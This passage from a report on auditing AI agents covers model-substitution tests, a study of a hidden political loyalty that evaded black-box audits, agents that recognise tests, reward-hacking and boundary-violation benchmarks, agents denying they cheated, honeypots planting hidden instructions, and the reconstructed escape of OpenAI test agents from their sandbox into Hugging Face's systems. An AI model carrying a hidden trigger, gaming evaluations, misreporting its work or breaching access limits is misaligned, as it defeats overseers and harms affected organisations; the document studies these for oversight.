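Most of the errors confused one substitute with another. Judging by the published scores, the tester mistook a substitute for GPT-4o in at most about one of 500 trials. But it misidentified the real GPT-4o in 2% of trials, which matters if most operators are honest. If one operator in a hundred uses a substitute, testing all hundred would probably expose that operator, but it would also wrongly accuse two honest ones on average. A single positive result therefore justifies further investigation but doesn't prove fraud.

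An outside evaluator may not be able to run this test, because it requires seeing the tool calls and the parser's error messages, which are usually in the operator's log. An evaluator who runs the website that the agent calls would see the requests that arrive, but not the malformed ones that the operator's software stopped. Zhao, Wu and Zhang assume that only the model differs and the harness is unchanged. This fits a company that runs its own agent on a hosted model and suspects the vendor of changing the model. An operator who controls the harness could defeat the test by stripping invisible characters or ending the session after one error.

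LLMmap, which Dario Pasquini and colleagues published in 2025, identifies models that only answer questions by their replies to chosen questions. Zhao, Wu and Zhang credit it with high accuracy but left it out of their comparison because it doesn't work on tool calls, so AgentTrace has only beaten weaker methods. Both methods identify only the model that answered the probes, so an operator who spotted the probes could send them to the advertised model and everyone else's requests to a cheaper one. Ruling that out would take something like cryptographic proof of which model handled each request.

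### Looking for behaviour that appears only on cue

Even an evaluator who knows which model is running may miss what it does in rare situations. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, created models with a hidden loyalty to one politician. The cue for this loyalty was a user expressing extreme views that would benefit the politician if acted on. Given the cue, the model encouraged the user to act. Otherwise it behaved like an ordinary assistant. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of conversations with the cue at all three model sizes, in at most 2.5% of similar conversations without it, and in at most one of 100 conversations about a different politician.

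The auditors had to get the model to admit the loyalty or display it. Lamerton and Roger varied how much the auditors knew at the start.

| Level | What the auditors knew | What they had to find | Verified detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | The objective | 0% |
| 2 | Models can also have secret loyalties | The cue, the politician and the behaviour | 0% |
| 3 | As level 2, plus the cue | The politician and the behaviour | 0% |
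| 4 | As level 2, plus the politician | The cue and the behaviour | 0% to 17%, depending on the model and technique |
| 5 | The cue, the politician and the behaviour | Confirmation | 18% in a separate check |

These figures come from five techniques: asking the model directly, writing the start of its reply, writing the start of its private notes, removing the chat format, and having it write both sides of a conversation. For each technique, the researchers ran ten prompts three times each, and they checked every apparent detection by hand.

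Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an AI agent that conducts audits by itself, for 20 conversations per model and level. At levels 1 to 3, Petri's scores could not reliably distinguish the loyal models from the unmodified originals. At level 5, human readers found the loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of Petri's conversations with the loyal models. But the smallest unmodified model also gave loyal-looking replies in 70% of its conversations, so an auditor who gets such a reply needs a control. Lamerton and Roger provided one by putting four other politicians' names into the same prompts. With the five fixed techniques, the behaviour appeared in 18% of replies when the prompts named the real beneficiary and in 4% to 8% when they named one of the others.

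Knowing the politician helped the auditors more than knowing the cue. The loyalty appears only when both are present, and ten prompts per technique leave little room to try different names, so auditors at level 3 might do better with a larger budget. But four of the five techniques need more control over the prompt than a customer of a finished agent usually has. The customer could ask directly, but that found nothing at the first three levels. Access to the training data would have helped more, because a language model reviewing samples of it could pick out examples related to the loyalty.

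The experiment used chat models without tools, the largest with 32 billion parameters, so the detection rates may not apply to commercial agents. But a test that lacks the cue will miss the behaviour whether the model is writing a reply or calling a tool.

### How much a clean series of tests can prove

Suppose an evaluator runs n independent probes and sees no violations. If the agent breaks its rules with probability p on each probe, the chance of a clean series is (1−p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on p:

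(1−p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. An agent with a violation rate above the bound would produce a clean series less than 5% of the time. Thirty clean probes therefore put the bound at about 10%, 300 at 1%, and 3,000 at 0.1%. A single violation raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

The formula requires the probes to be independent. In the loyalty audit, each set of 30 replies came from only ten prompts. If the three replies to a prompt are independent, the exact bound is 9.5%. If they always agree, the auditor effectively has ten observations, and the bound rises to 26%.

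The bound also applies only to cases like the probes. At levels 1 to 3, each loyal model gave 450 replies to the five techniques without a verified detection. Treating these replies as independent gives an upper bound of 0.7%, yet the same model displays the loyalty in about 70% of conversations that contain the cue. The figures differ because the auditors' prompts were very different from those conversations.

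An evaluator could avoid this mismatch by sampling the agent's real conversations, but those are in the operator's log, and rare cues would require a large sample. If one conversation in 10,000 contained the cue, the loyalty would appear in 0.007% of all conversations. The evaluator would need about 43,000 randomly chosen conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

An agent that recognises tests weakens the bound further. Let q be the share of probes that the agent recognises, and suppose it always behaves well on those. Then n clean probes limit its violation rate in real use to about:

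3 / ((1−q)n)

With 300 clean probes, the upper limit on the agent's rate of misbehaviour is 1% if it recognises none of them and 10% if it recognises nine in ten. If it recognises every probe, the tests give no upper limit on how often it misbehaves elsewhere. The evaluator rarely knows what share of the probes the agent recognises, and running more probes of the same kind doesn't reveal it.

### Tests in which the evaluator keeps the log

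An evaluator who runs the agent can also record its log. Gray Swan, an AI security startup, writes its own tests, runs new models on them and publishes the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December 2026. One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an agent satisfies a task's scoring system by cheating. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one example, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software builds. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

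| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The figures for the Claude models, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

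Chance can't explain the gap between the top and bottom of this table, but it could explain the gap between 0.8% and 1.1%. With one variant per scenario, each model would have 125 runs, and 0.8% would be a single run. Some scenarios must have more variants, because no whole number of runs out of 125 comes to 62.8%. Even so, repeated runs of one scenario resemble each other, and 25 scenarios are a small sample of the work people give to agents.

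Like other sandbox tests, these show how each model behaves in the evaluator's environment, not what an operator's product did for its customers. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, which makes the scores harder to game. But outsiders then have more trouble judging whether the scenarios resemble their own use.

A model can notice that a task looks artificial even when the test items are private. In its own report on GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI found more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated (discussed in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). That finding comes from OpenAI's tests, and the 0.8% alone can't show whether Astra recognised Gray Swan's scenarios as tests. It may have behaved just as well without recognising them.

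Even with a full log, someone has to decide which runs involved cheating. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that both human inspectors and AI judges can be unreliable. Efroni therefore plants shortcuts in programming tasks so that software can detect when an agent takes one. This works well for the planted shortcuts, but a judge would still be needed to catch shortcuts that an agent invents.

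The agent's own account is a poor substitute for a log. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that most of them would not admit to cheating when asked. An agent's account can also be unreliable when it has nothing to hide. *Design and Implementation of Agentic Orchestrations and Orchestration of Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents had tools for logging their own work. The researchers found the agents' logs unreliable when they compared them with the actual execution log.

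### What a finished task can hide

An agent can complete a task correctly and still open files it had no authority to open. To measure this, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built HarnessAudit, a set of 210 work tasks, such as processing a refund or reviewing an insurance request, in eight fields. In the main experiments, a team of agents with different roles shares each task. Most of the tools connect to simulated services, though the programming tasks use real files. Each task includes plausible ways to go wrong, such as using the record of a customer unrelated to the request.

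The test software records every tool call, data access and message between agents in a record the agents can't alter. After the run, the software compares the record with rules the agents never saw. For each role, these rules classify tools as required, unnecessary or forbidden, and specify who may receive which information.

Each run gets a completion score, based on checkpoints such as the final contents of a database. It also gets three boundary scores, for ordinary tools, data access and information flow. Each boundary score starts at 1 and loses 0.30 for a serious violation, such as a call to a forbidden tool, or 0.15 for a minor one, such as a call to an unnecessary tool. None can fall below 0, and the table shows the average of the three.

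| Model and harness | Task completion | Boundary score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| ChatGPT-5.4 in Codex | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| ChatGPT-5.4 in OpenClaw | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenClaw | 0.56 | 0.77 |

A reviewer who saw only whether the agents completed their tasks would rank Claude Code with Opus first among the ten configurations and Gemini ninth. Gemini has the highest boundary score by a wide margin, and also the best overall score, which combines completion, boundaries and two other measures. The paper's text reports a best overall score of 0.32, but its results table lists 0.41 for Gemini. Even among runs that met the strictest completion threshold, average boundary scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.76 across the ten configurations.

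Detecting different violations requires different parts of the log. A list of tool names and roles is enough to catch an agent using a forbidden tool. The reviewer needs the arguments of the call to notice that an agent used a permitted tool on the wrong customer's record, and the text of the messages to detect a leak. In the team experiments, most information-flow violations were leaks of sensitive content to a recipient the agent was allowed to contact, so a log of senders and recipients would not have exposed them.

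Agents scored lowest on data access in most configurations. Liu and colleagues interpret this to mean that agents chose sensible tools but applied them to the wrong records. Their scoring rules only partly support that interpretation. The data-access score counts calls to data-handling tools that the role was forbidden to use or didn't need. Using a permitted tool on the wrong record counts towards a separate measure of whether the agent's actions were valid.

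The low boundary scores also don't mean that most actions were dangerous. The agents saw their goal, role description and tools, but not the rules, and some penalties are for wasted effort. Penalties add up over a run, so an agent that takes more steps to finish a task has more chances to lose points. This may partly explain both the apparent conflict between completing tasks and respecting boundaries and the difference between teams and single agents. Single agents scored 0.91 for ordinary tools and 0.85 for data access, while teams scored 0.64 and 0.63.

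HarnessAudit measures how much information a final result leaves out, but Liu and colleagues did not ask people to judge the same runs with and without the trace. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* that human auditors often missed sabotage even when they had full transcripts. The auditors' AUROC, a measure of how well they distinguished sabotaged work from honest work, was 0.59, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

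### Reconstructing events when the log is missing

Sometimes only the agents' final text survives, for example after someone has pasted it into a report. Nian and colleagues, whose five conditions for judging an action appeared in the discussion of theory, tested how much an auditor could still recover from that text. They used a method from *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026).

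Each agent in a team has a secret key. As the agent writes, the key makes some tokens slightly more likely and others slightly less likely, in a pattern that also depends on the preceding text. An auditor who holds all the keys moves a window along the finished text and measures how well the text in the window matches each key. The auditor marks a boundary where the best match changes from one agent's key to another's, then attributes each resulting segment to the agent whose key fits it best.

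In teams of four to six agents, the method assigned between 81.8% and 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. It also recovered most of the order of the agents' passages, scoring 0.912 to 0.949, where 1 is a perfect match. It did much worse on transcripts with every agent's name removed, attributing 21.5% to 24.5% of cases to the right agent, compared with 0% to 4.2% for the baseline methods. An investigator who relied on it for such transcripts would still blame the wrong agent, or none, in more than three quarters of cases.

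The method recovers only who wrote which text, which is much less than the log contains. For the invented email of 4 March, it might show that the agent wrote the message, but not whether a person approved it or whether the agent sent it. The order of passages in a finished document may also differ from the order in which the agents communicated. Nian and colleagues state that the method can't check compliance with a policy or repair an altered record.

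It also depends on the operator preparing in advance and acting honestly, because the agents have to mark their text as they write it, and an operator who wanted to avoid blame could switch the marking off. The experiments covered accidental damage, such as missing names and scrambled boundaries, but not deliberate attempts to remove the marks. The approach suits prose better than tool calls. Zhao, Wu and Zhang warn that marking methods that change token probabilities can break the exact formatting that tools require.

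Nian and colleagues' other experiments suggest that keeping a good record is much easier than reconstructing one. They tested Aegis, a program that checks each of an agent's tool calls against the operator's rules before the call runs, then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person. Aegis also writes a signed, hash-chained record of the arguments, the output and the decision. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, while a language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond. It blocked all 48 attacks the researchers had prepared and raised false alarms on 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

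Most agent software in use may be far from this standard. Nian and colleagues also report that a scan of six open-source agent projects found 617 security weaknesses, 64% of which involved tools accepting unchecked input from the model. This is only indirect evidence about logging, and commercial products may be better protected. The researchers also built all the tools in these experiments themselves and have not yet done a complete audit of a deployed agent.

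Aegis would give an auditor the approvals, blocked attempts and arguments that ordinary logs often omit. Its record identifies the agent that made a call, but not the full chain of agents that delegated the work. Like any log the operator keeps, it also can't show actions that bypassed it.

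## Observation and surveys: other parties' records and operators' disclosures

An action that never reaches the operator's log may still be recorded elsewhere. Websites keep server logs of agents' visits, code repositories preserve the changes agents make, and some users save copies of whole sessions. These records cover agents in real use rather than in experiments, and the operator usually can't edit them. But they are incomplete, and it is often unclear whose agent acted, or whether it was an agent at all.

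### Websites' traffic records

In 2025 Cloudflare, a company that protects and delivers websites, tested whether the AI search service Perplexity respected sites that refused automated visitors. Cloudflare set up new domains and barred all automated visitors through robots.txt, the standard file that tells them which pages to avoid. It also used firewall rules to block Perplexity's declared crawlers. Information Age reported that Perplexity still gave detailed answers about the sites' content when Cloudflare asked about them.

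Judging from the server logs, a disguised crawler seems to have collected the content. After the firewall stopped the declared crawler, requests arrived from software identifying itself as Google Chrome on a Mac. According to The Decoder, this software used undeclared addresses and switched between networks, and Cloudflare saw the same pattern on tens of thousands of domains. When Cloudflare blocked the disguised crawler too, Perplexity's answers became vague. In the same test, ChatGPT stopped crawling.

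The change in the answers is the best evidence that the disguised requests were made for Perplexity, because the server logs showed only an anonymous browser. Cloudflare sells tools for controlling crawlers, so it had an interest in the result, but others could repeat the test.

Websites' logs can't show what prompted each request. Perplexity argues that an assistant fetching a page for a user works like a human assistant and doesn't have to obey robots.txt. But only Perplexity's own records could show which requests followed a user's question and which were bulk collection.

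Traffic totals are even less informative about individual agents. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear) reports that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human, but that includes crawlers collecting training data and pages for search engines. More than a third of the crawler activity on Cloudflare's network comes from bots that serve several purposes, and websites can't tell those purposes apart. Fortune (2026) cites a security company's estimate that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew about 80-fold (7,851%) in a year. Training crawlers still made up 67.5% of AI-driven traffic.

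### Marks in public code

Coding agents leave more durable evidence. They save changes to a project as commits and propose them to its maintainers in pull requests, and both are public if the project is. For their dataset *AIDev*, Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026) collected 932,791 pull requests by five agents from 116,211 GitHub repositories. They identified the agents' work by special accounts, labels attached by the agents' platforms, and details stored with each commit, according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026).

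A pull request shows what the agent changed, when, and whether the maintainers accepted it. But the accuracy of a pull request count depends on the marks used to identify agents' work. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories for several kinds of mark. In their October 2025 snapshot, a search for the bot account of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found 28,154 commits. Searching also for the text that Claude Code adds to commit messages raised the total to 850,157, about 30 times as many.

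That ratio may be somewhat high. Khosravani and Mockus checked a sample of message matches by hand and found that 75% were genuine across all the agents in that snapshot. If the same rate held for Claude Code, the ratio would be about 23. But neither search can find unmarked commits, and *Agentic Much?* (2026) notes that users can switch off the marks in an agent's settings.

Khosravani and Mockus also compared their commit counts with AIDev's pull requests. The periods overlap but are not identical.

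| Agent | Pull requests in AIDev | Commits found by Khosravani and Mockus |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| GitHub Copilot | 50,447 | 1,127,201 |
| Cursor | 32,941 | 0 |
| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

Counting only pull requests would suggest that Codex dominates and hardly anyone uses Claude Code, while counting only commits would suggest the reverse. Khosravani and Mockus attribute this to how people use the tools. Codex mostly works through pull requests, whereas Claude Code usually commits directly. When a maintainer merges a Codex pull request into a single commit, the agent's name often disappears.

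The choice of record changes what an agent appears to do. New features made up 45% of Devin's classified pull requests but 21% of its commits, while fixes made up 27% of the pull requests and 46% of the commits. The samples came from different projects, but Khosravani and Mockus consider the reversal too large to be a sampling accident.

Neither record contains the agent's instructions, the commands it ran or the attempts it abandoned. If an agent read a file of passwords and then submitted a harmless correction, the public would see only the correction.

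### Copies of whole sessions

GitHub runs its cloud agents on its own machines and publishes the log of each session if the project is public. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) collects 635,886 of these sessions, from May 2025 to September 2026, across 40,565 repositories with at least ten stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. A typical log includes the request, the agent's reasoning text, and every tool call with its arguments and result. The dataset also includes sessions that failed or produced no accepted change.

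This lets outsiders study what a pull request doesn't show, such as whether the agent ran the tests and what it did when they failed. The logs are still the operator's account, though readers can compare them with the resulting code. The published averages imply that roughly 11,000 sessions have empty logs, and so no tool calls to examine. A quarter of sessions don't record the model, and 98.8% of the recorded runs used GitHub's Copilot agent, so the dataset can't support broad comparisons between operators.

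This arrangement does not cover private projects. Richards and colleagues contrast their dataset with a Microsoft study of 13.5 million production conversations with coding agents. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, published totals from those conversations but not the logs.

Users can also keep their own copies. Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) built *SWE-chat* from the sessions of developers who had installed Entire, a tool that saves coding sessions and links them to commits. By September 2026 the dataset had almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 repositories, with prompts, replies and tool calls. More than 6,600 of them also included reasoning text. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combined an earlier part of SWE-chat with chat histories that developers had exported with another tool and published, for a total of 20,574 sessions.

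These copies show friction between users and agents that isn't visible in the finished code. In SWE-chat, users corrected, rejected or interrupted the agent in about half of all turns, and only 59% of the agents' code ended up in commits. But the developers chose to record and publish their work, and linking sessions to commits favours those that produced something to commit.

Baumann and colleagues estimated how much unrecorded failures could lower the average success score. A language model gave the recorded sessions an average of 73.2 out of 100. If users had also abandoned sessions that left no record, and these made up 30% of all sessions and scored zero, the average would be 51.2.

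A user's copy can outlast the operator's log, which makes it valuable after an incident, but an evaluator still has to consider whether the user edited it. If the copy came from the harness's own transcript, it also lacks anything the harness left out, such as the rejected replies that Dai and colleagues found missing from SWE-agent's logs.

### Agent or person?

Moltbook, a social network that opened in January 2026, was supposed to admit only AI agents. Its posts about machine consciousness and a new religion attracted worldwide attention. But people could tell their agents what to post, and a security flaw let anyone post directly under an agent's name. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026), an early study of 39,026 posts, treated them all as the work of autonomous agents.

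In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to separate the two using only the times of posts. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, software that wakes an agent on a schedule, typically every four hours or more. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at regular intervals and a person's interventions would break the rhythm. The measure is the coefficient of variation:

CoV = standard deviation of the intervals / mean interval

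An account with intervals of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours has a coefficient of variation (CoV) of about 0.2. One with intervals of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same mean but a CoV well above 1. Li treated values below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and values above 1 as a sign of human influence.

The data covered 226,938 posts over fourteen days, but only 9,838 accounts had the five posts needed to classify them. Of these, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced and 29.9% fell in between. None of the six viral phenomena that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous account.

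A partial check came when Moltbook went offline for 44 hours, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Accounts with irregular timing made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours after the restart, far more than their usual share. This fits Li's interpretation, since people who were actively directing their agents would notice the outage sooner, but it doesn't show that they wrote or requested any particular post. An agent that responds to news or messages would also post irregularly, and a person could schedule posts to arrive every four hours.

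Two other possible signs of human involvement, promotional wording and the characteristics of the owner's account, had no significant relationship with timing. Li sees these as separate dimensions of human influence, but the lack of a relationship could equally mean that timing is a weak measure of that influence. The operators' logs could resolve this for individual posts by showing whether a person had sent an instruction just before each one.

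### Recognising an agent by its behaviour

A website can often do better than Moltbook's readers because it can also record how a visitor connects and moves around the page. For *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built a website that recorded request timing, the technical details of each connection, and visitors' clicks, scrolling and mouse movements. They sent six agent systems, three conventional crawlers and human visitors to it.

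A simple classifier using four features identified every type of visitor correctly. Three of the six systems ran on the same model, so the differences among those three came from the software around it. Claude's and Gemini's agents made almost identical connections, but their mouse movements and keystrokes distinguished them. The classifier had less evidence early in a visit. After three requests, its F1 score, which penalises both missed and false identifications, was only a little above 60%.

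The perfect result comes from one purpose-built site and a fixed set of visitors. It doesn't show how well the method would recognise a new agent, an updated one, or one whose operator makes it imitate human behaviour.

#### Servers built as bait

Security researchers build decoy servers, or honeypots, to attract attackers. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr (2024) planted such servers with hidden instructions that a language model might follow but a conventional attack program would ignore, and measured how quickly the attacker responded. The hidden instructions became less dependable as newer agents learned to recognise and reject them.

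In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) describe decoys that make an attacker do something revealing to get what it wants. In one, an agent looking for access keys must name its model, write a short explanation for each request, and wait for the server's delayed answer.

The server's owner wants steps at which different agents behave differently. Pasquini and colleagues measure this with:

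δ = the average of TV(A, B) over all pairs of different agents A and B

Total variation distance (TV) is 0 when two agents give the same answers equally often and 1 when their answers never overlap. Suppose one agent chooses the username "admin" 70% of the time and another chooses it 20% of the time, and both choose "root" otherwise. The distance is 0.5, so a single login attempt is evidence of which agent made it, but far from conclusive.

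To identify the model, the method checks whether the agent has named a plausible one. If it hasn't, a classifier compares the agent's writing with samples from known models. The method identifies the harness by elimination. Some harnesses hide passwords from the model, so an agent that tries to log in with a row of asterisks must be using one of these harnesses. A delayed answer shows the harness's time limit, and the order of requests shows whether the harness runs several at once.

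In tests, this method identified the right model out of 15 about 90% of the time, and the right harness out of four 92% of the time. When the researchers told agents to give a false name, the agents' writing still helped identify them, though their stated names were useless. Unlike AgentTrace, the tool-call method from the experiments above, this method needs nothing from the operator.

These were the researchers' own agents, and real attackers may use models or harnesses that the researchers didn't test. Decoys also attract a biased sample, because some agents avoid them. Pasquini and colleagues cite an attacking agent that correctly identified open-source decoys 97% of the time when its instructions included tips for spotting them, and 19% of the time without the tips. A decoy's owner can decide in advance what evidence the attacker will have to leave, which is an advantage over relying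 on an ordinary victim's records, such as those that Hugging Face used to reconstruct an attack.

Even a correct identification shows only which model and harness an agent uses. Thousands of unrelated people can run the same combination, and the server's records don't show what they asked the agent to do.

### Identifiers and signed requests

Operators could remove much of this guesswork by identifying their agents. Most web software sends a short label, the user-agent string, with each request, but any program can copy another's label. A digital signature is much harder to fake. In Web Bot Auth, the operator publishes a public key and signs each request with the matching private key. The website uses the public key to verify that the request came from someone who holds the private key.

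Meunier and Major (2026), of Cloudflare and Google, set out the protocol in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force. An earlier version, the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026), required each signature to cover either the website's name or the page's full address, plus the signature's creation and expiry times and an identifier for the key.

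A website that kept a signed request could later prove to an outside evaluator that the key's holder had contacted it, and roughly when. If the signature covered only the website's name, it wouldn't prove which page the agent requested or what it entered in a form. The website could have changed those details in its own log, so an operator could dispute them. A signature over the whole request would be better evidence of those details.

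The signature also may not identify the person behind the agent. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* defines signed agents as ones that generally act for an end user, but the platform that runs the browser signs the requests. A website could trace a fraudulent order to the platform but would need the platform's records to find the customer. The signature doesn't show that an AI model took part, either. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that a conventional script can use the same identity.

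More agents have begun signing their requests. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that only one of 30 prominent agents, ChatGPT Agent, did so at the end of 2025. Seven published stable user-agent strings and IP addresses, while six used user-agent strings resembling Chrome's and connected from home or local addresses. By autumn 2026, Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory* listed Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore as signing by default, and Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai as verifying signatures. Lumar, which sells website-analysis software, still calls the practice "niche on the open web".

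Signing protects honest operators from impersonators, and websites can encourage it by giving signed visitors better access. But signing can't identify an operator who prefers to stay anonymous. In Cloudflare's test, Perplexity's declared crawler could have signed all its requests without revealing anything about the disguised one.

### What operators disclose

Operators' own disclosures are the remaining source. For the AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues selected 30 widely used, general-purpose agents from 95 candidates and looked for 45 pieces of information about each, as of 31 December 2025. They used public documents, demonstrations and correspondence with the companies, and did not test the agents' behaviour. A second person reviewed every entry. The companies had four weeks to send corrections, but only four of the 30 provided substantive comments.

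| Subject | Result among the 30 agents |
|---|---|
| Third-party testing | No information found for 23; documented for 3 |
| Internal safety results | None disclosed for 25 |
| Steps visible to the user | Detailed traces with reasoning for 10; summarised reasoning without detailed tool traces for 6 |
| Usage monitoring for the user | None, or only a notice on reaching a usage limit, for 12 |

The testing counts do not account for four agents. One seems to be Claude Code, whose entry cites a test built by Gray Swan, although Staufer and colleagues do not name Claude Code among the three agents with documented third-party testing. The number of agents with such testing depends on whether a developer's use of an outsider's benchmark counts. Either way, most of these agents had no public evidence of third-party testing.

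The developers of the underlying models are not especially open either. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores them out of 100 for how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and the index identifies limited third-party involvement as a problem. The companies and questions can change between editions, so a lower average does not necessarily mean that any particular company became more secretive. The index also concerns models, so even a high score would reveal little about how an operator records its agents' actions.

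#### Why silence doesn't mean there is no log

Staufer and colleagues use "None found" when they found no public information and "None" when they confirmed that something was absent. This distinction is easily lost when the results are reduced to a headline. For many business agents, public documents don't make clear whether anyone can monitor individual runs. Business customers might have a detailed dashboard that outsiders can't see, or the operator might keep full logs for its own engineers without mentioning them publicly. Microsoft's 13.5 million conversations show how much data an operator can hold without publishing it.

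An operator that shows users an agent's actions does not necessarily keep logs of them either. The Index records what a user can see of those actions, and an operator could display every step on screen and delete the record an hour later.

None of the Index's 45 fields covers how long the operator keeps its logs or whether a customer can export them. Those terms are in contracts and product settings and can differ between customers of the same provider. The 30-day default and no-storage agreements described earlier apply only to the model developer's copy. A separate operator may keep its own copy for longer, or may have to if a statute sets a minimum retention period.

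A customer who expects a dispute can use a tool such as Entire to save the record as the work happens, but has to install it before anything goes wrong.

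## Case reports: incidents reconstructed with and without the operator's logs

An organisation attacked by someone else's agent starts with its own records and may not know whose agent it was. The model-hosting company Hugging Face was in this position in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into its systems. Hugging Face, OpenAI and a three-person outside team each later reconstructed the attack. The outside team worked from records that OpenAI gave it. The three accounts cover the same few days, so a reader can compare what each party learned from its records.

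The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can exploit flaws in software. To pass, an agent must retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, from the program it attacks. Their sandboxes had no direct internet access, but the agents could install software through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted. They exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. They then took over a code-testing sandbox belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and attacked Hugging Face from there.

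### What Hugging Face could reconstruct

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, three days after the company shut the agents out. Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and it had noticed the attack because several of them were related. It could already report that a malicious dataset had run code on one of its data-processing machines, and that the intruder had then collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face also concluded that the intruder was an autonomous agent system, which had carried out many thousands of actions from many short-lived sandboxes.

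OpenAI was running its own models and had deliberately reduced their safeguards for the test. Hugging Face did not know whose system it was, and incorrectly suggested that the attacker was using either a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an open model with no restrictions.

Hugging Face published a much fuller timeline on 28 July. According to its summary, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the company recovered about 17,600 actions taken between 9 and 13 July. Its platform logs covered activity on its own servers. It relied on logs from the Modal customer's sandbox for the agents' commands, and had retrieved some of those logs while stopping the intrusion. It matched the two sets of records and used an AI model to decode most of what the agents had encrypted.

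Hugging Face was lucky to have the sandbox logs. The agents had left these logs, in effect a fragment of the execution log, on a machine outside OpenAI's control. If the agents had attacked directly from OpenAI's network, Hugging Face would have had only the traces on its own systems.

Both sets of records also contained some evidence of the agent's intent. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, told Fortune (2026) that the agent had run every destructive cloud command in a mode that simulates the command without carrying it out. Carreira concluded that it "wasn't trying to break things". Hugging Face inferred that its goal was to steal the benchmark's solutions. The only customer content it had opened was five datasets whose names and files suggested a connection to ExploitGym or to CyberGym, a similar benchmark.

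That inference is reasonable, but it doesn't show what a victim could have worked out alone. The 16 July disclosure offered no motive, and by 28 July OpenAI had publicly named its models, described the test and contributed to Hugging Face's post-mortem.

### How OpenAI discovered that the agents were its own

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI held the records of the agents responsible, but nobody there had yet linked them to the break-in. OpenAI's technical report describes how the company made the link over the next three days.

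On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems, where agents were still gaining unauthorized access. Nothing yet pointed to Hugging Face. The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials in files that agents had stored in an account at another company. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, the company confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. It had also found the same storage account and the hostname of OpenAI's Artifactory server. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible.

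The identification therefore came from comparing two sets of records. The hostname in Hugging Face's evidence was a good lead but would have been weak proof by itself, because attackers often work through machines they have taken over, as these agents did at Modal. The matching credentials and storage account made coincidence much less likely.

OpenAI announced that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. But according to the technical report, the alert came six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, and it concerned a separate attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure that played no part in the intrusion. The alert would not have gone off if the agents had stopped on 13 July.

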